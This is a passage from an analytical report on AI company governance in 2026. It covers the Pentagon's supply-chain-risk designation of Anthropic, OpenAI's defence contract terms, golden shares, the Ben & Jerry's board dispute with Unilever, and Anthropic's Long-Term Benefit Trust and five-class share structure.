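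On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law for hostile states that might sabotage a product or steal data, and that it did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

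Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory might come too late to matter much commercially. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

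The majority's reasoning also creates a problem for mission boards. If the Pentagon may exclude a supplier because it might restrict its own model, a committee that can halt a model on safety grounds looks like a similar risk. Trump went further in a June memo, which barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without government approval, a model that the armed forces depend on. Directors who found a dangerous flaw after a release would need the government's permission to withdraw the model from the military. The government can also order a company to halt a model. Constantin reports that it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in the same month.

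Goldblatt calls this kind of pressure "sovereign compulsion" and argues that no private company can resist it. Anthropic did resist for a while and suffered for it, although Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. A lawful order under that act binds a company however its board votes.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company.

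But the contract allows the military to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood in February, so later policy changes would not loosen the limit. The published text gives a date for one weapons directive, but the clause about human control has none.

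OpenAI relies more on technical control than on the wording of its contract. It provides the models only through the cloud, operates the safeguards itself and involves staff with security clearance in the work. Because the models do not run on the weapons themselves, OpenAI is confident that they cannot power fully autonomous weapons. These controls are probably a better protection than a contractual promise, as long as the military never asks for a different arrangement. If it did, OpenAI would face the same choice Anthropic faced about whether to refuse.

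Users objected to the deal, and Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. The Decoder wrote that "all lawful use" was open to wide interpretation and that the reaction pushed OpenAI to publish the details. On 2 March, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had warned about. The timing suggests that losing customers helped bring about the stricter terms. If so, this was an unusual case of competition strengthening a limit.

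### Conviction or legal form

Goldblatt treats the dispute as a test of corporate structures. OpenAI had the most elaborate arrangements for protecting a mission but did not visibly resist the government. Anthropic had less elaborate ones and a leader who was willing to risk the company. He concludes that the difference was "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

Amodei did take a large risk, but nothing in Anthropic's legal form required him to. A PBC's directors could have accepted the Pentagon's terms as a reasonable balance, and the statute would have fully protected them. His statement does not mention Anthropic's board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention its Foundation or its safety committee. As far as outsiders can tell, executives led both decisions, which supports Goldblatt's view.

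Still, two companies are a small sample, and they were in different positions. Anthropic's limits were already in signed contracts, and it would have had to give them up in public. OpenAI negotiated after Anthropic had refused, when the Pentagon needed a replacement, which may have helped it get terms it could describe as equivalent. If OpenAI's description is right, its executives had less to resist than Goldblatt assumes. Anthropic's refusal also won it customers, though Amodei could not have counted on that at the time.

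Legal form may matter later, once investors see what a refusal cost them. At an ordinary company without a controlling founder, shareholders angry about billions in lost business could elect new directors, who could dismiss the chief executive and sign the contract. At Anthropic, trustees elect most of the board, so the chief executive can refuse a government with less fear for his job. Part of what looks like conviction may therefore depend on the structure. However, there is no public sign that investors tried to remove Amodei, and the Trust has not had to protect him. The same protection would cover a chief executive who gave in. Mark Zuckerberg's voting control makes him at least as secure at Meta, where no mission binds him.

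Staff support probably mattered too. Several Anthropic employees publicly praised Amodei for holding out, whereas OpenAI's employees had used their influence against their board in 2023. The praise required little of Anthropic's staff, since nobody had asked them to give up a share sale. But executives can more easily lead employees into a refusal that hurts the company if those employees joined for its mission, and executives have years to recruit such people before needing their support.

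A structure also affects who leads next, because Anthropic's directors will choose Amodei's successor. A board can look for conviction when hiring a chief executive, though it cannot give conviction to one who lacks it. How much hiring for conviction helps depends on whether the people who elect the board still want such a leader after years of lost contracts.

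## Golden shares and mission guardians at other companies

Some founders and governments have tried to protect a few important decisions from a company's later owners by using a golden share. A golden share carries a veto or the right to appoint directors, usually with little or no claim on profits.

### How a golden share works

A company creates a golden share by listing in its charter the actions that need the holder's consent, such as selling the company, moving its headquarters or changing its purpose. The charter can also let the holder appoint directors, which is the main power of OpenAI's Class N share and Anthropic's Class T shares.

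A golden share keeps its power when a company sells more shares, because that power does not depend on how many shares the holder has. Suppose a public body owns 5 of a company's 100 ordinary shares, and the company sells 100 new ones to investors. The body's votes fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, but if it also holds a golden share with a veto over a takeover, the veto is as strong as before. Under a well-drafted charter, the other shareholders cannot vote the veto away. The golden share is its own class of shares, and any change to that class's rights needs the approval of its only holder, the public body.

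A veto lets its holder block decisions, but not run the company, persuade its staff to stay or supply the money it needs. OpenAI's directors had far more legal power in 2023 than a golden share gives, and they still backed down when employees threatened to leave. A veto also covers only the actions listed in the charter. Someone who can block the sale of an AI company may be unable to stop it from licensing its best model to a partner, which could have much the same effect.

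Investors might also challenge how the holder uses the veto. Fried and Reiter point out that a controlling shareholder of a Delaware company can owe fiduciary duties to the company and its investors when it blocks a decision. A holder who wants to protect a mission therefore needs the charter to say that the mission comes first in such decisions.

### The veto share in steward-ownership

Some private companies use a golden share to keep themselves from being sold. In steward-ownership, the people who run the company hold nearly all the votes but cannot take its profits or sell it for their own gain. Investors can hold shares that pay a return but carry no votes. An outside foundation holds the golden share, which carries about 1 percent of the votes and a veto over any sale or charter change that would undo the arrangement. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting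 trees, adopted this structure in 2018 and gave the veto to the Purpose Foundation.

The Purpose Foundation has an easy job, because anyone can see whether Ecosia's managers are trying to sell the company. A foundation with a veto over dangerous AI models would have to judge technical evidence that the company itself had produced and that experts might dispute. Steward-ownership also protects the stewards, because the foundation could not use its veto to dismiss Ecosia's managers if they ran the company badly without trying to sell it.

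### Governments with a veto

The British government began using golden shares in the 1980s to keep a say over who owned the state companies it was selling. Its share in the airport operator BAA let it block the sale of certain airports, and BAA's rules stopped any investor from holding more than 15 percent of the votes. Brazil's similar share in the aircraft maker Embraer gives it a veto over military programmes and changes of control, according to *Golden share* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

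A government can also decline to use its veto. Britain's golden share in Jaguar was meant to protect the carmaker from a takeover until the end of 1990, but ministers gave up the share in 1989 and Ford bought the company.

The European Court of Justice later ruled against several golden shares because they discouraged investors from other member states. In 2002 it struck down France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The court accepted that France could protect its oil supply, but objected that French law did not tell investors the grounds on which the minister might refuse them. On the same day, the court upheld Belgium's shares in two energy companies. The Belgian minister had to act by a deadline, could object only to protect energy policy, and had to give reasons that a judge could review. Britain lost its case over the airport operator BAA the following year.

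China uses small stakes to supervise internet companies. In 2021, state investors, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A 1 percent shareholder normally has almost no influence, so the value of the stake lay in the board seat.

The United States took a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The government can appoint a director and block US Steel from moving its headquarters, sending production abroad or closing certain plants early. The charter gives the veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. The administration has since used its position to stop US Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to R Street's *The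 Siren Song of the Golden Share*.

### A public stake in AI developers

The best-known American proposals of 2026 would give the government ordinary equity in AI companies, though commentators often call this a golden share too. OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, in talks that Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described as very preliminary. OpenAI presented the stake as a way to share AI's gains with the public.

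Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would give a sovereign wealth fund 50 percent of the stock in AI companies, and the fund would pay Americans an annual dividend of 5 percent. The president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Because ordinary shares lose influence when a company issues more, the bill would also require companies to hand over half of any additional equity. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes Sanders as wanting the government to use its votes and board seats "to block decisions that hurt our citizens".

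In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) distinguishes ownership that redistributes AI's gains from ownership that strengthens public oversight. A 5 percent stake would mostly redistribute gains, while a golden share would strengthen oversight without redistributing anything. A government that wanted to stop dangerous releases could therefore take a golden share, which would give it a veto and leave the profits to investors.

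A government veto would fix some weaknesses of private mission boards. A government has its own money and investigators, and it answers to voters. If it held the same veto at every American laboratory, staff who disliked a decision could not escape it by moving to a domestic competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A veto at every laboratory would also weaken the argument that if one company holds back, a less careful one will take the business, at least within the United States.

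But the government can already stop releases without owning a stake in the company. In June 2026, the same month as its order to Anthropic, the administration also got OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*. A golden share might give this power a clearer legal basis, but a law could do the same and would also cover companies that never agreed to issue such a share.

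Owning equity could make a government less willing to use its powers. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026. If halting a model cut that value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion with a 5 percent stake and $43 billion with Sanders's 50 percent. The smaller loss would be minor for the US Treasury, but the larger one would matter to politicians whose voters received a dividend from the fund. The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* reports critics' warning that government ownership would undermine AI regulation.

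In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, Avi-Yonah (2026) describes a plan under which companies would pay the Treasury in equity, split across their existing share classes in exact proportion. He considers it an advantage that the Treasury, like other investors, would then want the shares to keep their value. That helps with collecting revenue, but it gives the government the conflict of interest that mission boards were supposed to avoid.

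Political misuse is the most serious objection to a public veto. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, wrote that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" (Fortune, 2026). By then the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, by the Cato Institute's count, and *Of Golden Shares and Godwin's Law* (Jackson, 2026) put the number at several dozen by October. R Street warns that a government with a stake in an AI company could press it to change what its models tell people. The plant in Illinois illustrates the risk of political misuse, because keeping an unprofitable plant open has a lot to do with politics and little to do with the national security review that produced the golden share.

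R Street's older examples are weaker evidence because they involve ordinary state shareholdings rather than golden shares. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent so that it could defeat a resolution on voting rights. With a golden share, it could have blocked the resolution without spending anything, so golden shares may be easier to abuse than the Renault case suggests. R Street also argues that state ownership slowed Deutsche Telekom and disrupted Airbus, though it concedes that Airbus became a real competitor to Boeing.

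The Belgian rules upheld in 2002 suggest how to limit misuse. An AI golden share could let the holder object only on specified safety grounds, by a deadline and with reasons that a court could review. An independent agency, rather than the president, could hold the share. But safety grounds are much vaguer than a threat to the gas supply, and a judge would probably defer to the agency on most of them.

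Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers to keep ownership and regulation separate. In his model, people and governments around the world buy shares in an AI company, and the host government regulates it but promises not to seize it. He notes that Americans are only about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude almost everyone else from ownership and influence. An American golden share would have the same drawback, since a dangerous model might harm people anywhere in the world.

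### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Fried and Reiter have written the most detailed account of a company where self-appointed directors could override the owner. They study an ice cream maker. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, after the ice cream company's stock had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak by 1999. To win agreement to the sale, Unilever accepted an 11-seat board on which it would fill only two seats. The other nine would go to independent directors, who would choose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's court filing, *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026).

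Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance. The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. They could block any use of the trademark that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity, a power much like a golden share's veto.

The arrangement held for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, Unilever backed down after the directors objected. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever, but the two sides settled their disputes in private.

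They fell out publicly over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Activists had urged the board since about 2014 to end the West Bank sales, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the issue. In July 2020 the directors told management to plan an end to distribution in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live.

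On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022. The announcement also said the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the chief executive had added against the board's wishes. The directors told NBC that the announcement did not reflect their position.

Fried and Reiter think the directors went beyond their mandate. The merger agreement tied the mission to the company's historical causes, which they list as sustainability, support for non-profits, philanthropy, and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. The mission is also "nonpartisan" under the company's articles. However, the directors could defend themselves by citing the articles' reference to eliminating injustices in "international communities". Lawyers could easily disagree in the same way about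 what benefits humanity.

### The cost to Unilever

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued, the Israeli competition authority opened an investigation, and US senators criticised the company. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its market value within a short period.

The $10 billion fall in Unilever's value is weak evidence of how much the directors cost the company. Unilever was worth about $150 billion and published disappointing results in the same week. The headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Fried and Reiter mention the poor results but do not estimate how much of the loss came from the boycott. They also cite a report on the Unilever chief executive's September 2022 announcement that he would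 retire, but its headline attributes this to a failed deal with the drug maker GSK and an activist investor's arrival. The dispute clearly led to years of litigation and cost Unilever money, though probably much less than $10 billion.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring to him everything he needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. Zinger now owned the local business, so he no longer needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence.

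The directors sued Unilever for breaking the merger agreement and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later promised $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever then rejected Mittal's first choice of groups, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, saying Unilever was blocking donations and censoring their statements on Gaza, which Unilever denied.

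### How the owner emptied the board

In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, on whose board Mittal also sat, saying the trustees were resisting an audit. The foundation says Unilever's litigation lawyers orchestrated the audit. *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'* (Chapman, 2025) reports that Greenfield resigned in September after 47 years with the brand, saying Unilever had stifled its independence.

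In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025) reported that about a week later, Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year limit on board service. The limit counted years already served and disqualified the chair, Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors left on 1 January 2026 after not certifying Magnum's new code of conduct, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry's board* (2026). Only two of the eight directors remained, both with links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

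Magnum changed who was eligible to serve on the board, so it did not need the written request that the merger agreement required for removing a director. The former directors called this a purge, while Unilever called it a lawful use of the governance rules, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026). But Castel ruled that the directors, who were responsible for guarding the brand, could not sue on behalf of the company that owned it. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger,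 2026) reports that he acknowledged this limit was "in tension with" the authority the merger agreement gave the board.

Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports Cohen's claim that the company added the directors improperly, and its spokeswoman's statement that the appointments followed the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. They may therefore still care about the mission, though they also know what happened to their predecessors.

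Magnum has called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), and she is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

In spring 2025, van den Hoek judged in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025) that the independent board's composition had proved "surprisingly resilient", far more so than contractual promises. Within a year the board had no independent directors. A company that wants lasting guardians evidently has to protect more than the rule on removing them. It must also prevent the owner from changing their terms of office or conditions of service on its own, and give them a right to sue and money that the owner cannot withhold.

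### Guardians who do too much

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and staff all push for profit. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, since people who answer to nobody are free to start fights they cannot win. They call it "double trouble" when guardians hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of their own aim.

They consider Ben & Jerry's a double failure because the directors not only failed to stop the sales but made them permanent. They say the same of OpenAI's 2023 board. Fried told Fortune (2026) that Altman was still there, while the directors who cared about safety had gone.

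The Ben & Jerry's directors did not lose on every point, since Zinger did not get the English trademarks and the settlement promised money to Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. If so, the directors got some of what they wanted, but the public would want an AI company's guardians to do more than take a stand.

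The directors had too little power to carry out what they attempted, so "too much" is also a slightly misleading description. They could object to a licence, but Unilever controlled the staff and the money and found a way to transfer the business to Zinger. An owner of an AI company could try something similar by moving a model to an affiliate that the guardians do not control. With stronger powers, the directors might have stopped the sales, but Unilever's investors would then have suffered more.

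Intervening too much would also be less of a worry if the guardians were preventing disasters. If wrongly blocking an AI model cost investors $3 billion and a serious accident did $100 billion of harm, guardians could wrongly block 33 models for every accident they prevented and still do more good than harm. This assumes that no competitor releases a similar model instead.

Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's secure guardians are good for society. Their advice is mainly for investors. They think an investor override like Anthropic's makes double trouble less likely but also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

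### Foundations that need the profits

Foundations or charitable trusts control many successful companies and have avoided such battles. Fried and Reiter argue that this should not reassure investors in OpenAI, because most of these foundations need their company to make money.

| Company | Who guards the mission | What the mission needs from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80 percent of the votes | Cash for a school |
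| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most directors | A stable business, and cash for research and humanitarian grants |
| Ben & Jerry's, until 2025 | Independent directors with limited powers | Willingness to lose sales over social causes |
| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints the directors | Willingness to give up profitable but dangerous products |

If Hershey's directors gave up profits for some other cause, the trust would have less money for its school, and trustees who allowed this would breach their duty. Similarly, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk has a foundation that protects it from takeovers and funds medical research from the company's profits. If the foundation's purpose were instead to get insulin to everyone who needs it, regardless of what they could pay, it would clash with investors over prices, much as a safety board might clash with them over releasing a model.

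Even Hershey has had a serious conflict. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake so that the school would not depend on one company, and the stock rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervised the charity and was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. He was defending local jobs rather than the school's finances. The trustees gave up, and the price fell to $65. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

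In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that those owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. Earlier studies had found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as those with ordinary investors. Selection may explain some of these results, since founders tend to leave a foundation a business that is already doing well.

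Henry Hansmann and Thomsen also compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. The companies performed better economically when the foundation's board kept more distance from their management. This is an argument for giving a foundation and its company different directors, which OpenAI has mostly not done. The results suggest that a foundation can be a patient and competent owner. But the study measured economic performance, so it offers little evidence about whether a foundation would give up a large profit to protect strangers.

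### Judging from three companies

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicted with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors at the first two could not override the guardians, and both arrangements broke down publicly. Two failures in two cases are compatible with a wide range of failure rates. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the 95 percent range after two failures would be roughly 29 to 99 percent.

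The record looks better when measured in years. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its first open conflict, in 2021, and OpenAI has had investors and secure guardians for almost eight years, with one breakdown. That is two breakdowns in about 29 years, or one every 14 or 15 years, although two events are far too few to give a reliable rate. An investor who plans to sell within five years might accept that risk, but it is less comforting in a safeguard against a danger that may last for decades.

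The choice of companies also affects the count. Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their missions fit well with profit, and Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because they have no outside investors. The exclusions are sensible, but it is not always obvious in advance which missions will conflict with profit. Someone who studied Ben & Jerry's in 2015 might well have concluded that its mission fit well with profit too.

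Guardians' successes are also harder to find than their failures, because when directors quietly talk an owner out of something, neither side has much reason to publicise it. Fried and Reiter's source for the Waterbury factory dispute is a complaint the directors filed 14 years later, when they were suing Unilever over Israel.

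## A trust that elects the majority: Anthropic

At Anthropic, the mission guardians are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), who elect four of the seven directors. Since the company's stock market listing in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled the election of the other three.

### The design of 2023

When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it started from externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, including "fundamental threats to humanity". Because Anthropic was a PBC, its directors were already allowed to weigh these effects, but they answered only to stockholders and had little personal reason to put the public first.

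Anthropic created a different kind of stockholder by issuing a special class of shares, Class T, to the Trust alone. These shares let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. That number would grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. When it issued these shares, Anthropic also gave investors a board seat of their own. It phased in the Trust's power partly so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure, and partly because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult.

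The Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. No beneficiaries exist to sue a trustee who neglects this purpose, so the trust agreement reportedly gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The trustees are there to restrain both, so neither is an obvious choice to enforce the purpose on the public's behalf.

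Anthropic must also warn the Trust before taking certain steps that could greatly change the company. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the charter as amended in September 2026, these steps include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Such a warning would have helped the directors of Ben & Jerry's, whose owner handed the disputed business to somebody else.

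A right to be warned is weaker than a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be right if the Trust blocks decisions through the board. Trustees who object to the transfer of a model would have to persuade their directors to stop it, or replace those directors before the transfer goes through.

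### The trustees

The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board, which included two of the founders, chose the first trustees after a year-long search. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees have since chosen their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Trustees must tell the board's nominating and governance committee about an appointment in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, so at least one founder hears about each candidate before the trustees act.

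Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when announcing a new trustee in July. Without equity, they lack the motive that probably mattered most to OpenAI's staff in 2023. Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust does not mention trustees' pay. A modest fee would hardly matter, but a large one could make a trustee reluctant to annoy the colleagues who vote on renewing her term.

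The first trustees were:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Only Shah, who chairs the Trust, was still a trustee when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. By then the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who had joined that month.

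None of the four made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic has defended its trustees on other grounds. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". She also said Bernanke would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.

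These are good reasons to appoint Stubbs and Bernanke, and trustees who choose directors do not need to run safety tests. But trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on AI's risks, and they have to notice if a director has accepted a reassuring briefing too easily. At least one trustee should probably be able to read a test report critically, and the trustees had an empty seat they could have filled with such a person.

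That seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he favoured the company while he was a trustee. Still, banning trustees from owning stock achieves less if they can hope for a senior job at the company they supervise. Making them wait a year or two before taking such a job would reduce this problem with few drawbacks.

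### Five classes of shares

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company now has five classes.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent on general matters |
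| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1 percent on general matters |
| T | The Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. One of those seats belonged to investors until the listing.

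Class F is the more conventional of the two powerful shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Class T, a kind of golden share, is much rarer.

The founders' votes no longer depend on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. After that, they will own about 2 percent of the company and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote through Class F. Issuing new stock does not dilute the 50.1 percent either. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in the listing, according to Anthropic (2026), and those shares only divided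 the remaining 49.9 percent among more people.

In its prospectus, Anthropic justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. That may well be true, since the seven have already given up a good deal of business in their dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic built the Trust on the theory that people with large fortunes in the company need a check from people without them, and each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price.

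After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, all of it Class N, so neither can vote on general matters. But they have other kinds of influence. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. He adds that this does not show that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. The Trust has no power over these contracts except through its choice of directors.

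Anthropic has more cash to fall back on than OpenAI had in 2023. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and an accompanying private sale, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026. A supplier that threatened to withhold further financing would therefore have less immediate leverage, although Anthropic has agreed to spend about $900 billion over a longer period.

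### How the votes add up

A stockholder who wants outsiders to audit every new Anthropic model can put the proposal to a general vote. It will fail if the founders oppose it, even if every other investor supports it. The prospectus warns Class A investors that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' company casts its 50.1 percent as a block, as a majority of the founders decides. Four founders can therefore defeat the audit proposal even if the other three support it. Public investors decide the outcome only if no majority forms, for example because three founders are in favour, three are against and one is undecided. The Class F votes are then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so if Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favour of audits, the proposal passes.

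As founders leave, fewer are needed for a majority. Founder control ends once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. When three remain, two are a majority, so two people could control most of the general vote at a business worth more than a trillion dollars.

Even so, they could not elect most of the board. If the other three directors want to release a model, the Trust's four directors can stop them only by voting together, so the founders' side needs to win over only one of the four. If each Trust director had a 90 percent chance of voting to stop a dangerous model, and they decided independently, all four would do so about 66 percent of the time. Real directors influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Either way, the Trust's side could fail to stop a release if just one of its directors were absent, had a conflict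 of interest or had been persuaded by management.

Once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three general directors, and the board will move from annual elections to staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that American companies used to favour staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers. With seven directors split into groups of two, two and three, someone who controlled every vote would need two annual meetings to win a majority. This delay would matter most if the Trust had also ended, because investors cannot win more than three seats while it exists.

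### The empty seat

The Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. On 14 April, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. Anthropic had promised that the Trust would elect a majority by September 2027. After the announcement, Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really did.

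His hesitation was reasonable, because the Trust's directors were in the majority for less than seven weeks. In May, Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned, and the Trust did not promptly replace him. On 7 October the board consisted of:

| Elected by | Directors |
|---|---|
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and an empty seat |
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
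| Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi |

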